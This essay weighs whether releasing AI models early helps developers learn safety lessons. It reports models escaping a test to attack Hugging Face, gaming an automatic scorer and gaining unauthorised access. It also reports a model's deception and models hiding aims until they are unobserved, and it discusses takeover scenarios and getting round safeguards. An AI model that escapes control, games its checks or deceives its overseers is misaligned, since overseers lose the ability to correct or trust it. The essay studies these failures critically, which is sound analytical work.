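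The best reply is that large failures usually have smaller precursors. Before a system can escape all human control, others will probably escape briefly and get caught, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Developers can use these events to fix their methods while mistakes are still survivable.

Developers can also use several safeguards so that no single mistake leads to catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 statement describes layers of defence, from safety training to monitoring after release, all of which would have to fail before an incident occurred. If three independent layers each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. The company can then find and fix a fault in one layer while the others still work, which makes trial and error possible again.

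This reasoning depends heavily on the layers being independent. OpenAI's safety case before the September 2026 incident assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and one false assumption of that kind can weaken several defences together. If a shared flaw defeats all three layers in one case in 100, the true failure rate is more than ten times the calculated one. A capable model trying to escape would have reason to look for shared flaws.

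### Problems that stay out of sight

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In his essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that humanity will probably survive if this process is enough to align AI. He argues that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should therefore concentrate on the ways it could fail. He thinks the most basic of these is that nobody sees the problem.

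He compares AI training to a software company whose manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and eventually more.

Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the approved kinds more likely. The method removes faults that the judges notice, but it also favours faults that they consistently overlook, even if the model is too simple to intend deception. A company that trains a model until no problems are visible may have made the remaining ones hard to see. Fazl Barez's warning about GPT-6.1 Astra reflects a similar worry.

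Other problems stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works perfectly and spreads around the world, but nobody has thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The generator passes every test, and more tests of the same kind would only make people more confident in it.

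His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that took decades to become clear. It partly supports learning by doing, because no laboratory test of reasonable length would have shown the whole effect. But whole populations had been exposed by the time people understood the harm. If chatbots slowly made people more dependent or worse at judging evidence, developers might also learn about it only after the harm was widespread.

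Wentworth also borrows a distinction from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because there is no simple result to count. A thumbs-up button has the same limitation, since it records whether a user liked an answer, not whether it helped.

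The best objection to Wentworth is that he treats the process as either working or failing. Human feedback fixes some faults and hides others, and the balance may differ between methods. Finding a fault early can also lead researchers to a better method, even if their first repair only conceals it. Researchers are also developing ways to expose hidden faults, such as Anthropic's readings of Claude's internal activity. Once a fault is visible, developers can work on it in the ordinary way, although training a model to produce good readings could hide the fault again.

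This objection weakens Wentworth's conclusion about alignment research more than it strengthens the case for early release, because public use helps least with faults that customers enjoy or don't notice.

### Good behaviour as false reassurance

A model may have a clean safety record because it is weak, as OpenAI has acknowledged about its own earlier models. If a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the absence of an attack is no evidence of how well its safeguards would work on a model that could.

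A model may also behave well because it is under observation. In the extreme case, it would understand that bad behaviour leads to correction and would wait to misbehave until its developers could no longer correct it. A clean record would then be weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. If a model with such an aim had a 90% chance of revealing it in a year of public use, a clean year would reduce their estimate to about 1%. If the chance of revealing it were only 5%, a clean year would leave their estimate at about 9.5%. Further years of observation would add almost no evidence if the model were waiting for an opportunity that had not yet come.

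Defenders of release can reply that today's models are bad at hiding things. The models often write that they suspect they are being tested, and OpenAI's testers detected GPT-6.1 Astra's deception before its planned launch. Developers can study deception while it is still clumsy and have detectors ready for more skilful versions. Models in real use also have fewer reasons to suspect a test.

Developers learn only from the deception they catch. If they catch only the clumsiest cases, they may misjudge what deception looks like and how common it is. They can partly check this by training a model to conceal a fault and seeing whether their detectors find it, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

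Everyday use is also limited as evidence because a model with a dangerous aim would have little to gain by deceiving someone who wants a recipe. Even hundreds of millions of such conversations provide almost no evidence about what the model would do with control of a company's computers.

### When users' choices train the next model

Release can also change the next model directly, because some of what people produce with one model ends up in its successors' training data. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, studied what happens when people select that material. They use "iterative deployment" more narrowly than OpenAI does, to mean a loop in which developers release a model, users keep its good outputs, and developers train the next model on those outputs. They point out that the training data for GPT-3.5 included text people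 had made with GPT-3 and shared online.

The idea was tested on Qwen3 4B, a small model with four billion parameters, using three kinds of planning puzzle with 1,000 tasks each. The model had to rearrange stacks of blocks in Blocksworld, plan the work of robots on Mars in Rovers, and push boxes into place on a walled grid without trapping them in Sokoban.

In each round, the model attempted every task, and a computer program standing in for users discarded the solutions that did not work. The researchers added the working solutions to those from earlier rounds, keeping only the solution with the fewest steps for each task. They then trained the model on this collection to produce the next generation, so each generation learned only from solutions that earlier ones had found.

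After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in Blocksworld and Sokoban and by 401% in Rovers, averaged over three runs. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. The later models also solved harder problems. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. The researchers measured progress on the same tasks that supplied the training material, so the figures don't measure performance on new problems.

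The paper also proves that this loop is a form of reinforcement learning, even though nobody specifies a reward. In REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, each answer *y* to a task *x* pushes the model in the direction

R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to its parameters that would raise this probability fastest, and R is the reward. If the reward is 1 for an answer that users keep and 0 for one they discard, the discarded answers have no effect, and the method becomes ordinary training on the answers users kept. The researchers extend the proof to answers from earlier generations by weighting them suitably.

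The researchers in the experiment knew what the hidden reward was because they had chosen the program that checked the plans. On the internet, millions of people choose which answers to share, for their own reasons. Corrêa and colleagues warn that these choices could pull a model in the opposite direction from its safety training, and that biases could build up over generations of models. If people mostly shared answers that flattered them, for example, later models might become more flattering without anyone at the company deciding that they should. A signal buried in web text would be harder to trace than the user signal in OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy update, which the company had added itself and could look for when something went wrong.

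The study did not involve real users or measure any safety property, so it gives no direct evidence that harmful traits spread in this way. Training on a predecessor's outputs may make successive models more alike, which would help old lessons hold. But it can also make the next model more capable and change its behaviour in ways the developer did not choose, which could make those lessons less reliable.

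### Robinson's resignation and the nuclear comparison

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic explaining his resignation, he wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that the failures become larger as systems become more capable.

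A safety employee who quit OpenAI wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error can't lead to disaster. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he also thinks the industry has not even defined alignment, and he worries about models that behave differently once they are out of testing.

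Robinson's main examples, including the breach of Hugging Face, are failures that began in tests inside the company. They are evidence against the habit of moving fast and fixing problems afterwards, which a laboratory could have even if it released nothing to the public.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reported that OpenAI was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company's record in 2026 supports the claim that it is willing to stop, but two of its pauses came after models had already got past its restrictions, which is close to Robinson's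 complaint. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's claim better, because the company acted before the public had the model.

The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests, since OpenAI's 2025 statement also took its idea of layered defences from aerospace and nuclear power. Those industries also learn from failure. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to improve safety and share lessons from running their plants.

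Aviation has more safeguards in place than AI does before it relies on learning from failures. A regulator must approve an airliner before it carries passengers, and backup systems turn many faults into near misses instead of crashes. AI laboratories could adopt similar safeguards and share their near misses with one another, but they would find it harder to be confident that the safeguards work. Engineers can calculate a good deal about how metal fatigues or how a reactor overheats. If Robinson is right about alignment, AI developers have no comparable understanding of the systems they are trying to make safe.

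### Which lessons are likely to carry over

Monitoring skills are likely to transfer to more dangerous systems. A company that has learned to keep complete logs, investigate odd cases quickly and stop a model within seconds can do the same with any later system. Its specific detectors may become outdated sooner. For example, a detector that reads a model's written reasoning becomes less useful when models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

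Patterns of misuse should also carry over fairly well, because people change more slowly than models. Others will try the tricks that the spies used on Claude in 2025, and developers who have seen those tricks will be better prepared, though a stronger model may make new ones possible.

Developers still train models partly on human approval, a cause of sycophancy that is likely to persist. Tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI's rule that such a fault can block a launch, therefore remain useful for later systems, but the tests will need to become more demanding. It is easy to check whether a chatbot praises a bad business plan, but much harder to check whether a very capable model is telling expert reviewers something false that they would like to believe.

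Lessons from today's systems seem much less likely to apply to a first engineered pandemic. Weaker models could not give the necessary help, so their record does not test the safeguards, and there is no common, minor version of the event for developers to learn from. Developers might see nothing unusual in their logs, and an outbreak could spread for weeks before anyone connected it with a conversation. Experience with ordinary misuse would help with detection, but a filter that stops 99% of attempts, which is a success against scammers, could still allow a catastrophe when the attempts are to build a pandemic pathogen.

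Lessons from today's systems are slightly more likely to hold for a first serious loss of control, because developers have already learned about weak sandboxes and gaps in monitoring from smaller escapes. In those incidents, however, the companies could still shut the models down and investigate afterwards. A serious loss of control would begin when they could no longer do so, and developers have no experience of that.

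## Whether society needs public release in order to adapt

The fifth step of OpenAI's argument is that releasing weaker systems early gives people outside the company time to prepare. This could help even if few of the lessons a developer learns from those systems hold for dangerous ones. Altman wrote in April 2026 that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time.

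This argument rests on the claim that people, institutions and defenders prepare only for what they can see and use. A school is unlikely to rethink homework until pupils hand in essays written by a chatbot, and a bank's security team can't test its systems with a model it doesn't have.

The bank's security team needs the model itself, but people can sometimes adapt just by knowing that a capability exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, gives the example of image generators. People who know that these can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can be suitably suspicious of photographs, even if they have never used a generator.

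Altman also says that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, or people could hold that power in a decentralised way, and he wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. Spreading power would be a reason for wide access even if nobody learned anything from it.

### The case against delaying release alone

Some people who fear catastrophe also want early release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in late June 2026, comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its author considers the conclusions tentative.

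The essay uses a simplified cycle to describe how an AI system might seize power. A company finishes a model and uses it internally, partly to do AI research. The model helps build a more capable successor, which the company releases. If the successor wants to take over and can, it does. Otherwise, the company puts it to work on research and the cycle repeats.

The disaster in this story happens after a public release, but the essay argues that holding each model back until tests show it is safe would be intervening in the wrong place, because the dangerous model's goals depend on the earlier model that built it. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 takes over a company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5, so a test before some later release would come too late.

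A company could in theory refuse to release any system capable of taking over. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work for long. Such a system might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it. Competition would push the company to release something so useful. The system could also escape, or someone could steal it.

Delaying only the public release of a model widens the gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI available to outsiders, because the company keeps using its best model and building the next one. The gap is roughly the length of the delay multiplied by the speed of progress, so if AI research became three times as fast, a four-month delay would leave outsiders three times as far behind as the same delay would today.

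The author expects a wide gap to do several kinds of damage. Governments and the public would understand less of what is coming and have less time to react. Frontier capabilities would stay with a few people, who could use them to gain extreme power. Outside researchers couldn't study the best models or use them for safety work. The author thinks that giving access only to selected partners would lose most of the benefits of public release.

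The recommendation is therefore that a company should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use. A stronger proposal, in a footnote, is that companies reverse the usual order for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, releasing them to the public before using them for that research.

Many people inside the companies also think the dangerous step is AI building its successor. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes an open letter from July with more than 1,000 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories know the work well, but the letter records their fears and doesn't measure the risk.

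### What early release could cost

One of the two objections the author takes most seriously is that public release helps people who want to build biological weapons or attack computer systems. The author thinks the risk of catastrophe is quite low for models at the level of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was then withholding. For the first models that pose a higher risk, delaying release would probably reduce misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because release also equips defenders and shows people what the risks are. In the longer term the author expects delay to do more harm than good, since safety would depend on how well society had handled the whole transition.

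Whether society needs public release may also depend on the danger. Biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse to help with such weapons without hampering many defenders. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can make the same request, so refusing it can hamper defenders too.

The essay even sketches a rival strategy that might be best against misuse, in which a company would never push the public frontier forward and defenders would always have much better models than attackers. This would cost a lot of revenue and require discipline. If the public version then suddenly caught up, society would face a large jump it had not prepared for.

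The other objection is that rivals can use a released model to speed up their own AI research, or train their models on its outputs. Dangerous systems would then arrive sooner, and the leading developer would have less room to slow down. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Developers could try to block the use of their models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has started to do.

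A more practical difficulty is that a company under commercial pressure will find one half of the recommendation, "do not delay release", much easier to follow than the other, "slow down internally". A company that follows only the first half still has its next model in training on the day it releases the current one. The author concedes that delaying release might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use. One reader of the essay also guessed that models used internally pose a much greater risk of takeover than released ones. If so, release helps mainly by letting outsiders see enough to press the company to slow down.

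### Danger before release

METR had made a related argument a year and a half earlier but proposed a different remedy. Testing a product before it goes on sale makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before its developer releases it. Someone could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. A company can stop using a model internally, but the weights could still be stolen for as long as they exist.

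METR accepted that tests before release are necessary, but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at least before widespread internal use. It asked them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, protect model weights better, monitor internal use, strengthen protection for whistleblowers and publish policies that independent experts can scrutinise. A developer could do all of this without releasing a model.

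METR's approach depends on developers disclosing enough for others to prepare. A company might leave out something embarrassing or not know what its system can do. In either case, outsiders with access to the model could find out for themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Both arguments can draw on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was more capable and did most of the hacking. OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

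OpenAI had missed several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and that staff looked into an alert on 27 June but let the test continue. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July.

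OpenAI concluded that security and safety have to keep pace with capabilities. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which may have encouraged the behaviour. At OpenAI's request, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded that the models could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected part of OpenAI's first account, which had said that the models were trying to get the test's answers.

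The incident confirms METR's main point, since a model that was never for sale harmed a company that could not have known it existed. Outsiders also knew little about similar incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Axios reports that after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

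Existing law would have done little to fill this gap. Booth found that no laws governed the security of internal deployments, and that California and New York did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's act, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others then weakened it. European reporting rules may not cover the prototype either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

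It is harder to argue that earlier public release would have prevented the attack. Releasing the prototype without safeguards would have greatly helped criminals, but adding safeguards might have prevented it from ever showing the behaviour that mattered. Better monitoring, or stopping the test in June, would have been a more direct remedy.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face had started its investigation with its own open-source models, and OpenAI only later added the company to a programme for trusted security users. Earlier access might well have helped Hugging Face, but a programme for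 defenders could have provided it without a public release.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already tried such a middle course with Claude Mythos Preview. It began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026, after a new 24-hour alignment review. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only in later, monitored internal use. In one case, according to Booth, Anthropic realised that Mythos had gained unauthorised access when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from it. Anthropic learned what the short review had missed by having its own staff use the model.

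On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos generally available. It judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

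Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, supported the decision to withhold the model. He called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public altogether, but he thought the two cases were very different. OpenAI had been cautious about GPT-2 because it didn't know what would happen, whereas Mythos posed a specific danger, because releasing it would have let anyone with a credit card obtain ways to break into nearly all the world's software.

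In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that the model or its users rated high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. Anthropic did not give the total number of flaws found by partners that had been fixed.

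The record is more detailed for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The table combines Anthropic's May figures (some reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body) with the latest counts from Anthropic (2026). The November figures also include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
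|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Mythos found flaws faster than people could confirm, report and repair them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Society's defences therefore improved slowly, even with a warning and privileged access to the best tool. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have brought in more people to help, but it would also have let attackers find many flaws that nobody had yet repaired.

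A weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, did rather well by comparison. Business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies could fix their software directly, whereas open-source repairs had to go through volunteers. The two totals cover different kinds of flaw, but they suggest that defenders gain a lot from wide access to a good model, even if it isn't the best.

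### Critics of the restricted release

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought Anthropic had gained mainly publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details. He is right that outsiders couldn't check most of the results. His claim about Mythos's ability is weaker. On ExploitGym, an academic test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, Mythos succeeded 157 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times. That lead isn't enormous, and the test measures a somewhat different skill from finding flaws.

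In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. Among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed 202. At least 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so waiting had wasted some effort. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he drew these figures from Anthropic's own records and agreed that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws.

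By contrast, *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. The author saw some benefit in the delay but thought the wider gap did more harm. The disagreement with Mowshowitz is partly about which harm to count. A wave of cyberattacks could be terrible without being a global catastrophe, and the essay mainly weighs the delay against the danger of an AI takeover.

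Anthropic widened access on 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use began, by releasing Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted users. A company can release most of a model's abilities while holding back the most dangerous ones, so the choice between release and delay is less stark than the essay suggests.

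Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals but couldn't identify them, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws and that the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It still trained a new filter, which also blocked harmless requests more often. The White House adviser David Sacks, quoted by InfoQ (2026), had said the administration wanted Fable generally available again as soon as possible. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day.

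In October Anthropic replaced the single group of Glasswing partners with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### How much learning requires the public

The options differ in who learns from them as well as in how much they teach.

| Option | What it teaches | Who learns | Who is exposed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | How all kinds of people use and misuse a system, and how habits and institutions change | The developer, users, researchers, governments, rivals and criminals | Any user, and people who never use it |
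| Staged release | Common faults and many rare ones, before everyone has the system | The developer and the first groups of users | The first users and people around them, then more at each stage |
| Trusted-user access | How well the system does specialist work, and which defences need repair | The developer and its partners, and others if they publish | Partners, and the public if someone leaks or misuses the system |
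| Internal use | How the system behaves in long, real tasks | The developer, and others only if it reports what it finds | Staff, and outsiders if the system escapes or someone steals it |

Defenders need access, but there are far fewer defenders than consumers. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and later added roughly 150 more. Even if every hospital, bank and maintainer of important software joined, their number would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The main drawback is that somebody has to choose who gets access. A small hospital or an unknown volunteer may have more to lose from an attack than Apple and less chance of being chosen.

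Investigators need public release even less. METR and Redwood read transcripts to learn why OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The researchers who got around Fable's safeguards worked for Amazon, a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic could have asked them to try before the release. Governments can also examine a model early, and Anthropic has promised the US government more of this access.

Mythos is also evidence against the claim that people prepare only for what they can use. Anthropic reported that Project Glasswing had prompted many organisations without access to Mythos to check their own software with public models. The company has an interest in saying so, but the response is plausible because people can act on a credible warning about a specific danger.

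Finding rare failures takes a large number of users, but not hundreds of millions. Suppose OpenAI gave a new model to 1% of its weekly users, or nine million people, and each had one conversation with it. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would have a 99.99% chance of occurring at least once. The other 99% of users could wait while OpenAI looked for it. For harm that builds up over months, a longer trial would help more than a larger one.

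Some effects of AI arise only when most people use it, so nobody can learn from a small trial how schools cope when most pupils have a chatbot, or how hiring changes when every applicant uses one to write applications. But people can learn a good deal about these effects from models that are already public, and holding back a more dangerous model for some months would not stop that learning. The case for releasing the newest model quickly is stronger if progress is so fast that experience with older models soon becomes useless.

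Broad access is more clearly necessary to Altman's argument about power than to any of the arguments about learning. Giving frontier models only to large companies and governments would add to the advantages they already have. But a subscription to a hosted model does little to correct this, because the developer still controls the model and keeps its best systems for itself. Everyone who had started using Fable 5 lost access on 12 June, three days after its release.

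## The charge that safety language covers for present harm

People who accuse OpenAI of using safety as a cover for selling products often run four complaints together, although each needs different evidence:

- Relabelling: the company describes injuries to users as feedback, so that harm counts as progress.
- Priority: it firmly refuses to help anyone cause a catastrophe, but gives a user in crisis a hotline number and carries on with the conversation.
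- Distraction: talk of future catastrophe draws attention and regulation away from present harm.
- Unfalsifiability: good outcomes vindicate early release and bad ones become lessons, so nothing can count against it.

OpenAI could be guilty of any one of these and innocent of the others.

### Injuries as feedback

Matthew Raine made this charge when he asked the Senate for whom the stakes were low. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher of science at the Florida Institute of Technology, had made a more general version of it in 2023, in an article for The Hill titled *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. Altman had recently told OpenAI's developer conference that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address AI's safety problems. Mizrahi called the phrase "utterly empty as a safety measure", because repeatedly releasing products does not fix their known faults. He compared this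 to a drug company urging people to start taking a drug with known safety problems so that they could get a feel for a world in which such drugs worked better.

Release alone fixes nothing. But OpenAI has explained elsewhere how it turns what it observes in use into new tests, and in April 2025 it withdrew a sycophantic model within days. The policy therefore has some substance, though Raine's question is about the people who are hurt before a problem is fixed.

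An injury is still a loss even if people learn from it. Air accident investigators learn from crashes, but nobody counts a crash as progress, partly because the investigators also report how many people died. OpenAI's two posts about the sycophantic update described the fault, its causes and the planned changes, but did not estimate how many users it had harmed, so readers could not weigh what the company had learned against the harm.

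OpenAI treats the gravest allegations differently. It denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and says he broke the terms of use, rather than calling the death a lesson. A court may agree, but this defence fits poorly with the argument for early release. When sued by a family, OpenAI holds the user responsible for an unexpected use of ChatGPT, even though it argues for early release by saying such uses are valuable because the company can learn from them.

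### Refusals and hotlines

The complaint about priorities starts from a difference in how ChatGPT is meant to respond. If someone asks for help with a biological weapon, the model should refuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes further barriers in case the refusal fails, including monitoring that catches malicious users and limits on who gets access.

If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT directs them to professional help. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an online directory elsewhere. It also says ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. The user can then continue the conversation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police in September 2025, citing privacy.

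The Raine family's lawsuit makes a similar complaint, alleging that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but let conversations about self-harm continue.

A chatbot can treat a suicidal person differently from someone seeking a weapon without taking the risk less seriously. Refusing to help with a weapon removes the danger, but ending a conversation with a suicidal person may leave them alone. Some clinicians' descriptions even suggest that chatbots are too quick to turn such people away. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Crisis Now that a chatbot usually answers a person in crisis with "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else".

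The comparison is fairer when a user asks for dangerous information. A model can refuse to describe a suicide method as firmly as it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, and still keep talking to the person. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, so their case does not depend on arguing that it should have ended every conversation.

### What the risk frameworks cover

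A better test of priority is which dangers can stop a launch. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached the "High" threshold in one of them needed adequate safeguards before release. To qualify for tracking, a capability had to create a risk that met five criteria:

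- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm is "net new", so people could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is felt immediately, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

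OpenAI said it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision because it did not think the risk met the criteria. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for models and its investigations of misuse, and would keep studying how models affect emotional well-being.

Harm to people in crisis might meet more of these criteria than one would expect. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that ChatGPT made things decisively worse for 120 people a week. That would be more than 6,000 people a year, enough to count as severe if most of them died or were gravely injured. Death is also irreversible. The criterion this harm is most likely to fail is novelty, because people died by suicide long before chatbots existed. That criterion makes sense for spotting dangers that society has no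 defences against, but it gives a company no reason to neglect a familiar harm that its own product is making worse.

Other companies have drawn similar boundaries. OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy in 2025 set its main thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but only where it could cause harm on a severe scale.

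Companies also work on consumer safety outside these frameworks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May update that looks for signs of risk building up over time, which a check on single messages could miss. The update responds to a weakness in how ChatGPT handled long conversations. But for years such work could not stop a launch. OpenAI did not promise to block launches over sycophancy and similar faults until May 2025, after the failed GPT-4o update.

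Published research shows a similar imbalance. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The study searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with risks in real use, such as misinformation, medical settings, persuasion and false answers. About 4% of the companies' papers covered these subjects. Six corporate papers covered effects on behaviour, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

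These figures are weaker evidence about priorities than they appear. The universities' figure was only 6%, so commercial motives cannot explain the whole gap. A keyword search misses relevant papers that use other words, and a company can fix a product without publishing research about it. The count found no corporate paper that covered addiction or relationships, which seems to conflict with the 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI on loneliness and dependence, though that trial may have been published too late to be counted.

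It is also doubtful that OpenAI has consistently put preventing catastrophe first. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was looking for a new head of preparedness, a post that had lacked a permanent holder. The following summer the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company disputes this and says the team still exists. If the newspaper was right, commercial pressure may threaten work on both catastrophic risk and present harm, and more attention to one need not come at the expense of the other.

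### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harm

In March 2023, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that imagined "powerful digital minds" drew attention from harms that companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

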